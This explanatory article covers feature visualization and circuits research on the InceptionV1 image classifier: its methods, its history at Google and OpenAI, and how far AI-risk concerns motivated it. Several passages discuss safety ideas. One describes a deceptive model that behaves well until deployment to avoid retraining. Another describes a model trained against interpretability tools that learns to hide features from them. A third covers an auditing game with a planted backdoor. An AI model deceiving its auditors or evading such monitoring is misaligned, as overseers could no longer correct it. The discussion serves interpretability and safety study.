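# Feature visualization and early circuits research on image classifiers as AI safety research

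## What were researchers looking at inside image classifiers?

Feature visualization is a technique for finding out what one part of a neural network responds to. A researcher starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step until it strongly activates that part. Circuits research studies the connections between parts to try to work out what they compute together. Between 2015 and 2020, a small group of people, first at Google and then at OpenAI, applied both methods to networks that classify photographs. Some of them were worried about what more powerful AI systems might do. Their work grew into the field of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

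### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, with three for each pixel giving the amounts of red, green and blue. An image classifier takes in that grid and puts out a score for every label it can give. The classifier is a network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. People train it by running labelled photographs through it and nudging each weight in the direction that raises the score of the right label. They don't write rules for recognising fur or wheels. After training, the network labels most photographs correctly, but the training process doesn't show why.

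A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, a filter, at every position of the image. Here is a filter that responds to a vertical edge:

```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

Consider a greyscale image in which 0 is black and 1 is white, and every row of pixels is 0 0 0 1 1 1, so the left half is dark and the right half is bright. At each position, the filter multiplies each of its nine weights by the pixel beneath it and adds the results. Over the three leftmost columns, every pixel is 0, so the sum is 0. One column to the right, the filter's last column covers white pixels and the sum is 3. After one more step, the sum is 3 again. At the far right, the filter covers only white pixels, so the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum is 0.

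The network then adds a fixed number, the bias (say −1), to each sum and replaces any negative result with zero. This replacement step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The sums 0, 3, 3, 0 become 0, 2, 2, 0, which are the filter's activations.

If we flip the image so that the bright half is on the left, the sums are 0, −3, −3, 0, and all four activations are 0 after the bias and the ReLU. So this filter only detects edges whose dark side is on the left. A second filter with the signs reversed would detect edges whose dark side is on the right, and a detector in the next layer with positive weights to both filters would respond to either kind of vertical edge. InceptionV1, the network used in most of this research, has roughly this kind of detector in its second layer.

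Later layers repeat the same operation on a larger scale. The difference is that their input is no longer three colour values per pixel but the activations of every detector in the layer before:

a<sub>k</sub>(p) = ReLU( b<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> w<sub>k,c</sub>(d) · a<sub>c</sub>(p + d) )

Here a<sub>k</sub>(p) is the activation of detector k at position p, and b<sub>k</sub> is its bias. The first sum runs over the detectors c of the previous layer, and the second over the cells d of the filter, nine of them if the filter is 3 × 3. Activity in the earlier detector at that relative position excites the later detector if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

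A layer runs many filters at once, and each produces its own grid of activations, called a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube, with position in the image along two sides and the channel along the third. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses the word "neuron" only for one channel at one position, whereas the later circuits articles call the whole channel a neuron, since the layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. Counts of neurons for the same layer can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The circuits definition is more useful for asking what a network has learned.

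### InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet, in homage to Yann LeCun's LeNet 5. It won the classification task of that year's ImageNet challenge, in which programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled examples had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The winning entry's top five guesses missed the right label for 6.67% of the images. That entry averaged the predictions of seven versions of the network over 144 crops of each photograph. With one network and one crop, the error rate was 10.07%.

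The network was small by later standards. Szegedy and colleagues reported weight counts for each layer, which add up to about 6.8 million, and estimated that a few high-end graphics processors could train it within a week.

The network begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, which interpretability researchers label conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine "Inception modules" follow. Each module runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters side by side, along with a branch that pools neighbouring activations, and joins the results into one layer. These layers are named mixed3a and mixed3b, then mixed4a to mixed4e, then mixed5a and mixed5b. The second module, mixed3b, has 480 neurons: 128 from the 1 × 1 branch, 192 from the 3 × 3 branch, 96 from the 5 × 5 branch and 64 from the pooling branch. A label such as 4e:55 means unit 55 of mixed4e, the seventh module.

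A pooling step between the groups of modules halves the width and height of the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Later layers therefore keep less detail about position, but they have more neurons. After the last module, the network averages each neuron's activations over the whole image, which leaves 1,024 numbers. A final set of weights turns those into 1,000 class scores, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities.

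The table gives the size of five layers. The descriptions of mixed3b, mixed4c and mixed5b follow *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019).

| Layer | Positions | Neurons | What the layer mostly represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | edges and colour contrasts |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | textures and simple patterns |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | eyes, leaves, water and other things that many classes share |
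| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | more sharply separated versions of these |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | combinations close to the output classes |

Sand and water are distinct in layer mixed4c, and both count towards the class "sandbar". In layer mixed5b, the two seem to have fused into one pattern of activation. Researchers had to work out these descriptions themselves, because the network labels each activation only with a position and an index. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote in Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that asking which neurons are active normally gets an answer like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which doesn't help even experts.

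The introduction to the circuits articles in the online journal Distill puts the number of neurons to explain at around 10,000, large but within reach of a group effort. This figure is rough. The twelve named layers contain about 5,800 neurons, and the small layers inside the modules, which compress the input before the computationally intensive 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters, bring the total to about 7,300. The rest presumably comes from the output units and from two auxiliary classifiers that the designers attached during training and removed afterwards. The first five layers, where the circuits researchers started, hold only 1,056.

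*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains that the researchers chose GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not yet know why. That was a good reason to start there, but it makes success in reading InceptionV1 weaker evidence about networks in general than success on a randomly chosen network would have been.

### Who did the work, and when

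The core idea predates GoogLeNet. In June 2009, Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Université de Montréal published *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, which proposed characterizing a hidden unit by searching for the input that activates it most. They called the method activation maximization. Their networks were not convolutional and were trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of the nine random starting points they tried for a unit led to roughly the same picture. Erhan later moved to Google and helped design GoogLeNet.

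Work at Google also made the method famous. On 18 June 2015, software engineers Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka and intern Chris Olah published *Inceptionism*. It showed images in which a network had amplified whatever one of its layers detected in a photograph, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. Two weeks later they released the code as *DeepDream*, and people began using it to make art.

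In the original post, the three also generated images of what one network had learned to recognize as a dumbbell, and the dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without one. This is a single anecdote, but it is an early case of someone using a visualization to notice that a network had learned something its trainers didn't intend.

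DeepDream mostly amplified whole layers. *Feature Visualization*, published in Distill on 7 November 2017, applied the technique to individual neurons throughout GoogLeNet and discussed at length how to make the pictures readable. The pictures showed what a neuron responds to, but not how the network uses that response. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) addressed this gap in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published on 6 March 2018. They combined the pictures with attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributed to the output. A user could see that a floppy-ear detector had responded and how much this raised the score for "Labrador retriever". Olah was by then a research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. The team also released Lucid, a software library that let others make such pictures.

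Exactly a year later, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* introduced the activation atlas. It took activations from a million images, arranged them on a map by similarity, and made a picture for each cell of the map. The aim was to give an overview of the combinations of neurons that activate together, rather than to study neurons one at a time.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues first published their circuits work on 10 March 2020, in *Zoom In*. All six authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and three of them (Olah, Shan Carter and Ludwig Schubert) had been among the seven who wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. *Zoom In* built on earlier articles about what neurons respond to by examining how the weights between neurons produce those responses. According to its note on author contributions, this effort began in 2018, when Olah first tried to explain neurons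 in terms of their weights. Gabriel Goh extended the work, Nick Cammarata applied it to larger circuits and made the most detailed study of curve-detecting neurons, and Schubert analysed another family of early detectors. Michael Petrov, Carter and others built the tools.

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series in Distill that grew to nine articles. Distill existed partly to experiment with forms of scientific publishing, and the thread was one of those experiments. It published short articles on a single family of neurons or a single circuit, too narrow for an ordinary machine learning paper, with comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Previous contributors decided which new articles to add, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. This was a lighter filter than normal peer review, and Distill asked readers to treat the articles as early, exploratory research.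 It is therefore more important to know how the findings fared when other people tested them.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recalls that he and Olah left OpenAI to start Anthropic, made interpretability central to the company and turned the work towards language models, with the first mathematical groundwork in 2021. He dates the field's vision era from 2014 to 2020. Amodei runs Anthropic and warns that his history is coloured by what he saw himself, but its order of events matches the published articles. Researchers have since returned to InceptionV1 with newer tools. Gorton (2024) studied its early layers, and Bozoukov (2025) studied its later ones in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*.

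### Why the dates matter

Some people who work on AI safety think the field lost time in its early years by neglecting experiments on real models in favour of theory. Others answer that the models available before 2019 were too weak to show the problems that mattered, so experiments on them could have taught little about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Vision interpretability is evidence in this dispute because it was experimental work on a real model from that period, and some of the people doing it had safety in mind.

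The circuits articles appeared from 2020 onwards, but the network they studied dates from 2014, when activation maximization was already five years old. The researchers needed clearer pictures to work from rather than a stronger model, and they didn't have them until 2017. The work also needed people willing to spend thousands of hours, by Olah and colleagues' estimate, studying individual neurons.

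## How far was the work motivated by AI risk?

The first full account of how Olah thought interpretability could make AI safer appeared in November 2019, four years after DeepDream and after *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and the activation atlases had been published. This rationale could have been added after the work was done, so it helps to look first at what the researchers wrote earlier.

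### What they wrote before 2019

Olah was taking AI accidents seriously by June 2016, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes five research problems about accidents, which it defines as unintended, harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, the robot might switch off its vision. It might also knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket.

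*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions understanding what goes on inside a neural network in one line near the end, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy, fairness and economic policy. It isn't one of the paper's five problems. The line cites four works, all on visualization, and Olah wrote or co-wrote two of them, including the *Inceptionism* post behind DeepDream. None of the experiments that Amodei and colleagues propose involves looking at neurons. Elsewhere they use "transparency" in a different sense, to describe an agent that acts in a way that makes its goal easy to guess or that has reason to be open with its supervisors.

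They also avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought could lead to imprecise speculation, but they expected work on practical problems to help with long-term risks too. The paper shows that one of the main people in vision interpretability cared about AI safety before *Feature Visualization* came out and saw the two subjects as related. It doesn't show that he already saw visualization as an important way to prevent accidents.

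*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in March 2018, provides more specific evidence. It opens with three reasons for explaining what networks do, which are confidence about how they will behave in the real world, detecting bias, and scientific curiosity. Any careful engineer might give the same reasons, but Olah and his co-authors also discussed training models on human feedback, where people rate what a model does. A fault may not show up in the situations people rate, so they suggested letting people use an interpretability interface to rate how the model reached its decision. They added that a model trained this way might learn to look right in the interface and fool its trainers.

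That proposal is about alignment and appeared 20 months before the fuller account. It is the best evidence that the safety rationale wasn't invented afterwards, though it is a short passage in a long article about interface design.

### Four routes to safety

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave the fuller account in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger 2019). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The post set out what Hubinger had learned from a long exchange with Olah, who by then led an interpretability team at OpenAI called Clarity. Hubinger warned that it was his own interpretation, but Olah replied underneath that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". The post is therefore good evidence of what Olah thought in late 2019, and weaker evidence of why he had worked on DeepDream in 2015.

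Hubinger listed four ways in which interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance.

Auditing came at the top. Before releasing a model, its developers would use every tool they had to check what it had learned. If it had learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but could differ from it later, they would discard the model and train another. Hubinger called this a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. Ideally, the developers would also audit weaker systems along the way to find problems early.

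An audit like this only works if the model isn't trying to deceive the tools. Some safety researchers worry about a deceptive model, one with its own goal that behaves well until deployment because it can tell that misbehaving would get it retrained. An audit could catch many ordinary faults and still miss this deception.

The Clarity team wanted tools that would find faults reliably, and they measured their progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a trained network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher gets only the altered network and has to work out what changed. She can use interpretability tools, but she can't look at examples that the network gets wrong, because a few pictures of pets labelled "rifle" would make the game too easy. She might instead trace the connections backwards from the rifle class and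 find dog and cat detectors where she expected detectors for barrels and triggers.

In the auditing game, somebody knows the right answer, which is rarely true when people interpret an ordinary network. But the auditor is looking for a fault that a colleague planted, not one that the network itself is hiding, and faults that arise in training might be harder to recognise. Hubinger gave no results for the game, and Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, wanted to know how well the auditors had done. Other teams later ran auditing exercises on language models.

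The second route was deliberate design. Machine learning researchers mostly improve their models by trying things and keeping whatever raises a benchmark score. With better tools, they could work out why a model succeeds, change it on purpose, and learn more about when it is likely to fail. Olah hoped that this would change what people in the field found acceptable. Similarly, people who have seen an engineer analyse a bridge properly notice when nobody has done so, while people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not think to worry about building a bigger one.

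The problem is that trial and error works very well. In a comment under the post, Olah described a cluster of InceptionV1 neurons that detect curved three-dimensional surfaces and all form in one place in the network. After a lot of thought, his team concluded that adding neurons there might help a network recognize 3D shape. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results.

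The third route was the one from 2018, feedback on a model's reasoning during training. Teachers do something similar when they ask students to show their work. To see how it could go wrong, go back to the network that drew dumbbells with arms attached. Suppose its trainers want it to stop using arms as a clue. They could train it to minimise this sum:

total loss = classification error + λ × (measured contribution of arm detectors to the "dumbbell" score)

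λ sets the weight of the second term. The network can reduce that term by learning to recognise the bar and the discs at each end, as the trainers intend, or by carrying the information about arms in neurons that the measuring tool doesn't identify as arm detectors. The loss falls either way, and using the tool in training has made it less reliable for telling which happened.

This objection has held up. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a later post on the same idea, concludes that applying it to language models in the straightforward way is almost definitely a very bad idea. The post makes an exception for interpretability tools good enough to detect all of a model's problematic thoughts, but treats that as unlikely.

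A related project at Clarity was "model diffing", a method for comparing two models and describing their differences in terms of high-level concepts. Hubinger suggested that an overseer could use it to track how a model changes during training.

The last was "microscope AI", Olah's alternative to the usual plan for advanced AI, which is to build agents, systems that take actions in the world. He proposed training a model only to predict data, then opening it up and reading what it had learned. People would use that knowledge to decide what to do. Hubinger illustrates this with Google Translate. Instead of translations, a microscope version would give you everything the system has implicitly learned about the languages themselves.

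Olah thought that agents trained by trial and error for reward could go wrong in many more ways than systems trained to predict or classify. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, described the appeal of a microscope differently, saying that it doesn't model the consequences of its own outputs and so can't plan a manipulation. He thought it was still unclear whether anyone could safely train a capable enough model.

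Olah expected microscopes to lose out to agents, and was mostly betting on the other three routes. He thought microscopes might be viable if the whole field changed direction, or if the leading AI developers were far enough ahead to accept a handicap. Filan's review used Go as a test case. Go programs had been stronger than any human for several years, and players had learned a lot from their moves and their estimates of who was winning. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs.

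All four routes depend on people being able to understand a network thoroughly. Olah compared this to decompiling a program, which turns machine code back into something a programmer can read. He thought the result might be as long as the Linux kernel but would be faithful to the network. Asked what "faithful" meant, his colleague Gabriel Goh proposed in the comments that you should be able to swap the readable version in for the original with no loss of accuracy. Olah said his belief in interpretability this strong was one of the biggest differences between him and many others in AI safety. He also forecast that models would become easier to interpret as they improved, up to about human level.

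### Would it speed up AI development?

People who understand networks better may also build more powerful ones sooner, which counts against interpretability research if more powerful AI is dangerous. Hubinger asked about this directly, and Olah agreed that it was a real downside.

He replied that interpretability would speed up AI progress only if design based on understanding beats trial and error and automated search. In that case, the field would also move to building systems it understands, which should help a lot with alignment. Otherwise, interpretability wouldn't speed up progress but would still be useful for auditing.

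A commenter called Raemon pointed out that this leaves out the case where opaque methods can never reach general intelligence, and a moderate amount of understanding might be enough to build it but too little to make it safe. Hubinger thought this unlikely, since evolution produced general intelligence by blind search and opaque methods were already proving powerful. Given how far such methods have come since 2019, he seems right to have doubted that they could never reach general intelligence.

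Olah thought interpretability was so far behind trial and error as a way to improve models that he expected it to help with safety well before it sped up AI progress. He wrote that he would have been more cautious about this argument if interpretability had already seemed to be accelerating progress. The best example he could offer of interpretability improving a model came from an earlier Distill article on checkerboard patterns in generated images.

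This seems a reasonable defence of the work as it stood in 2019, but it is weaker as a long-term policy, for a reason Olah gave in another comment. In 2018 he had asked a number of machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all of them wanted to use it to improve their models. He therefore expected the field to grow fastest once it became useful for capabilities, which is also when the objection starts to matter.

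### Curiosity, and colleagues who disagreed

Olah's interest in networks doesn't seem to have started with safety. In January 2015 he published an essay, *Visualizing Representations*, which compares a neural network to a telescope, through which you learn a little about the instrument and much more about the sky. This comparison already contains most of the idea of microscope AI. The passage Hubinger quotes from the essay is about understanding data and doesn't mention accidents. DeepDream came five months later. Olah wrote in 2019 that he took about two more years to work out how to use DeepDream as a scientific tool, so it is hard to describe it as a safety project.

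He also wrote that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism", having spent almost seven years obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks. He was answering a comment about whether the research would keep making progress, so he was contrasting finding the work beautiful with expecting it to succeed. He could have cared about safety in either case, so the remark doesn't imply that safety was a pretext.

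Distill, the journal Olah helped found, had aims that make sense without reference to AI risk. Researchers built careers on conference papers with record benchmark scores, and Distill offered credit for clear explanations and for studying existing models. According to Hubinger, Olah saw this as a way to move the field towards deliberate design, so for him it also served a safety purpose. But he gave other people ordinary scientific reasons to join. They could do good work without much computing power, and there were plenty of easy discoveries left. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits and pathways.

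Olah gave much of the credit for the ideas in the post to a community loosely centred on Distill, including his own team. For example, Shan Carter and the writer Michael Nielsen had shaped the idea of microscope AI, and Nick Cammarata had coined the name. He added that not everyone in this community would agree with his views, particularly on safety and strategy. By 2021, when he was at Anthropic, he was describing unforeseen safety problems as a big part of his motivation, though this is later testimony and again comes from one person.

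It is fair to say that AI risk partly motivated Olah from 2016 onwards, and at least one argument that his co-authors put their names to in 2018. That description is too strong for DeepDream, and it can't be extended to everyone who worked on these articles. There is also little sign that safety concerns determined which experiments the group ran. A researcher with no opinion about AI risk could have chosen InceptionV1 for the same reason the group did. If the results turned out to be useful for alignment, that would be evidence that useful research could be done on the models of the time. It would be much weaker evidence that people who set out to work on alignment could have known to pick this project.

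## How does feature visualization work?

Feature visualization uses a gradient to adjust an image's pixel values, much as training uses one to adjust a network's weights. The weights stay fixed during feature visualization. For each pixel value, the gradient gives how much the result would change if that value rose slightly.

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
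2. Run the image through the network and record the activation of the chosen neuron.
3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each pixel value a little in the direction that raises the activation, then return to step 2.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the fourth step as:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

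Here x is the image, a(x) is the activation, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

Suppose the 3 × 3 patch beneath the vertical-edge filter from earlier starts out plain grey, with every pixel at 0.5. We'll use the filter's sum before the bias and the ReLU, because the gradient is 0 wherever the ReLU outputs 0, which leaves no direction to move in. The gradient for each pixel is the weight above it, which is −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. With η = 0.1, one step darkens the left column to 0.4 and brightens the right column to 0.6, and the sum rises from 0 to 0.6. After five steps the left column is black, the right column is white and the sum is 3. The patch now contains the edge that the filter detects. Its middle column is still grey, because those pixels don't affect the sum.

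Deeper in the network, the gradient depends on the current image, so it has to be recomputed at every step. Different starting noise can also lead to different pictures.

### Choosing what to maximize

Most versions of the method fit one formula:

x* = arg max<sub>x</sub> [ L(x) − λR(x) ]

L(x) is the quantity to maximize. R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The simple procedure above has no penalty. *Feature Visualization* compares five choices of L, written here with a<sub>k</sub>(p) for the activation of neuron k at position p and z<sub>c</sub> for the score of class c:

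| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| One neuron at one position | a<sub>k</sub>(p) |
| One neuron at all positions (a channel) | Σ<sub>p</sub> a<sub>k</sub>(p) |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>p</sub> a<sub>k</sub>(p)² |
| A class score before softmax (a logit) | z<sub>c</sub> |
| A class probability after softmax | e<sup>z<sub>c</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup> |

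Most of the article's pictures use the second target, which tends to repeat a neuron's preferred pattern across the image.

DeepDream could turn a cloud into a bird because its objective squares each neuron's activation, a. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so each neuron influences the image in proportion to how active it already is. If a cloud slightly activates some bird detectors, the next step makes it more like a bird, which activates them more and increases their influence on the following step.

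To visualize a class, maximizing its logit usually works better than maximizing its probability. Suppose a network has three classes, each with a logit of 2, so each has a probability of one third. Raising the first logit to 5 brings the first class to about 91%, but so does leaving it at 2 and lowering the other two to −1. An optimizer can therefore make "dumbbell" almost certain by removing evidence for the other classes, without making the image look more like a dumbbell. This is the standard explanation, though *Feature Visualization* also mentions the possibility that softmax makes the optimization harder.

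### Why the simple version produces noise

The simple procedure mostly produces noise when run on a real network. The neuron responds strongly, but the image is full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Lowering the learning rate doesn't fix this.

These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network mislabels them. The same kind of gradient step can find both. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples also produce fewer of these patterns, which supports the connection.

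Part of the cause is the way networks shrink their grids. A filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 moves two pixels at a time, so on a row of seven pixels it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each contribute to two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 contribute to only one. The gradient passed back through this layer therefore tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, which makes a checkerboard in two dimensions. Max pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because it sends the gradient back only to the largest activation in each neighbourhood. *Feature Visualization* presents these effects as an important but incomplete explanation.

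Removing high-frequency noise makes a picture easier to read, but it may also remove detail that the neuron responds to. Zhu and Cangelosi note that earlier work found networks can classify new images well using fine detail that people can't recognise.

### Three ways to get a readable picture

The most direct remedy is to penalize high frequencies. Total variation, a common penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A flat grey row scores 0, a row with one edge (0 0 0 1 1 1) scores 1, and a striped row (0 1 0 1 0 1) scores 5. But this also penalizes edges, which might be what the neuron detects. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, does slightly better.

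Transformation robustness reduces noise by randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each optimization step. Noise patterns are fragile. They depend on exact pixel positions, so they no longer activate the neuron strongly after these changes. The objective becomes the average activation over many such changes. Even small changes help a lot, especially when combined with a frequency penalty. The resulting picture may understate how much a neuron depends on exact position, angle or size, though this is probably a minor problem for rotations of a few degrees.

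The third family uses a learned prior, a model of what real images look like. For example, a researcher can take a network trained to generate photographs and search only among the images it can make. This gives the most realistic results, but it may be impossible to tell which parts came from the classifier and which came from the generator. In the earlier example of dumbbells with arms attached, a generator that was also trained on few dumbbells without arms might draw the arm even if the classifier did not respond to it.

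Simpler penalties have a similar problem. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximizing L(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(L(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Penalizing total variation, for instance, amounts to assuming that smooth images are more likely, so some of the smoothness in the resulting image comes from the method.

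### Searching among waves instead of pixels

The largest technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was probably a change in how the program represents the image during the search. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate every pixel or two. The program can then adjust the waves instead of the pixels:

x = F<sup>−1</sup>(w · z)

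The program adjusts the numbers in z, w is a fixed scale for each wave, and F<sup>−1</sup> turns the waves back into pixels. In photographs, broad waves carry much more energy than fine ones, so w is larger for broad waves. With this scaling, the values of z for a typical photograph are about the same size at every frequency.

The scale w affects each step twice, because the gradient for z is w times the gradient for the wave, and a change in z changes the wave by w times as much. If w is 1 divided by the frequency, a plain gradient step moves a wave of frequency 10 a hundredth as far as a wave of frequency 1 with the same gradient. The 2017 recipe uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each number's step according to its recent gradients, so the ratio is closer to a tenth. In both cases, broad shapes form before fine detail.

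Colours need a separate correction because the red, green and blue values in a photograph tend to rise and fall together. The researchers measured this correlation in the training images and switched to colour coordinates that remove it. They called the combined result a decorrelated space.

This is preconditioning, a standard technique in optimization. Unlike a penalty, which changes which image gets the best score, preconditioning leaves every image's score unchanged and only alters the direction and speed of the search. But a neuron's activation has many local maxima, so a search that takes a different path may end at a different one. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the preconditioner only speeds up the search or also works as a regularizer. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that ordinary gradient steps were slow. But the preconditioner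 reduced high-frequency patterns even with every other remedy turned off.

The distinction matters less in practice because researchers stop the search at some point, often after a few thousand steps. If fine waves grow slowly, the final image will then contain less fine detail than one that fully optimised the objective.

### The 2017 recipe and Lucid

The standard images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.05, in the decorrelated space. At every step, the program applied these transformations in order:

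1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Feature visualization gets its information about real images only from what the network has learned and from general statistics of frequency and colour. It doesn't require a photograph of the thing the neuron detects.

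Lucid, the team's software library, let users choose the network, the objective and the way of representing the image separately. Its tutorial calls it "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream". *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) then explored more ways of representing the image, for both art and research. Lucid depends on an old version of Google's TensorFlow software, and its documentation says that it doesn't support TensorFlow 2 and that volunteers maintain it. Others adapted it for the rival system PyTorch under the name Lucent.

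### The dog-head detector that responded to fur

One optimized image shows one way to activate a neuron strongly, and there may be others. To look for them, "Feature Visualization" (2017) optimized several images together and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between the images.

The term starts from a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of neurons in a layer is active in the same places:

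G<sub>i,j</sub> = Σ<sub>x,y</sub> layer<sub>n</sub>[x, y, i] · layer<sub>n</sub>[x, y, j]

Here x and y are positions, and i and j are neurons. The sum over positions discards the information about where in the image the activity occurred. The diversity term then compares the matrices of every pair of images, a and b:

C<sub>diversity</sub> = − Σ<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>b≠a</sub> [ vec(G<sub>a</sub>) · vec(G<sub>b</sub>) ] / [ ‖vec(G<sub>a</sub>)‖ ‖vec(G<sub>b</sub>)‖ ]

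Here, vec writes a matrix out as one long list, and the fraction is the cosine similarity of two of these lists. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. If one image activates only the first neuron and another activates only the second, their similarity is 0. If both images activate only the first neuron, but in different corners, their similarity is 1, so moving the same pattern to a new place doesn't count as diversity. The program maximizes the diversity term together with the neuron's activation.

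Unit 143 of layer mixed4a shows why the diversity term helps. The unit's single optimized image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so the unit looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur. The researchers then checked real photographs that activate the unit, and these broadly supported this interpretation. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, which should not activate a detector for dogs' heads.

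The diversity term led to the new hypothesis here, but the hypothesis still had to be tested against photographs, because optimizing for different images can itself add unrelated details, including eyes. The variety can also be unnatural. For a neuron in mixed5a that responds to balls, the method found several types of ball but didn't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. For some neurons, it found things with no obvious connection, such as cats, foxes and cars.

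### Why not just look at photographs?

The main argument for optimizing an image is that it separates what causes a neuron's response from what merely accompanies it. Searching a dataset for the photographs that activate the neuron most is simpler, but it doesn't separate the two. Suppose a neuron detects beaks, and most of the birds in the dataset are standing on grass. The top photographs may all contain grass, and then you can't tell from them whether the grass matters. If changing the grass wouldn't change the activation, its gradient is zero, so optimization won't add grass to the image.

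Optimization can also show things that a fixed dataset can't, such as how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well. And it can reveal what a set of photographs has in common. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, studied a feature whose top images had no object or texture in common. The optimized pictures consistently showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, which made it much easier to notice that the photographs shared a diagonal composition.

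That example also shows the weakness of the argument. In one setting, the optimized picture activated the feature at 10.6, while the highest value the researchers saw in normal operation was between 3 and 4. An optimized image shows what would activate a feature most if the input could be anything, which may differ from what activates it in use. Photographs show the feature at ordinary strengths as well as extreme ones. The best case for optimized images is therefore that they suggest hypotheses to check against photographs, as with the fur neuron. Researchers later tested whether people learn more from optimized images.

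### Deeper networks

The 2017 recipe worked well on GoogLeNet but poorly on many of its successors. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how to relate them. The resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs, and adding more transformations didn't help. They didn't see this problem in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that in very deep networks the high frequencies eventually get through despite the scaling.

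Their method, MACO, removes the program's control over how much of each frequency an image contains. Every wave has a magnitude, its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = arg max<sub>φ</sub> E<sub>τ</sub>[ L( τ( F<sup>−1</sup>(r e<sup>iφ</sup>) ) ) ]

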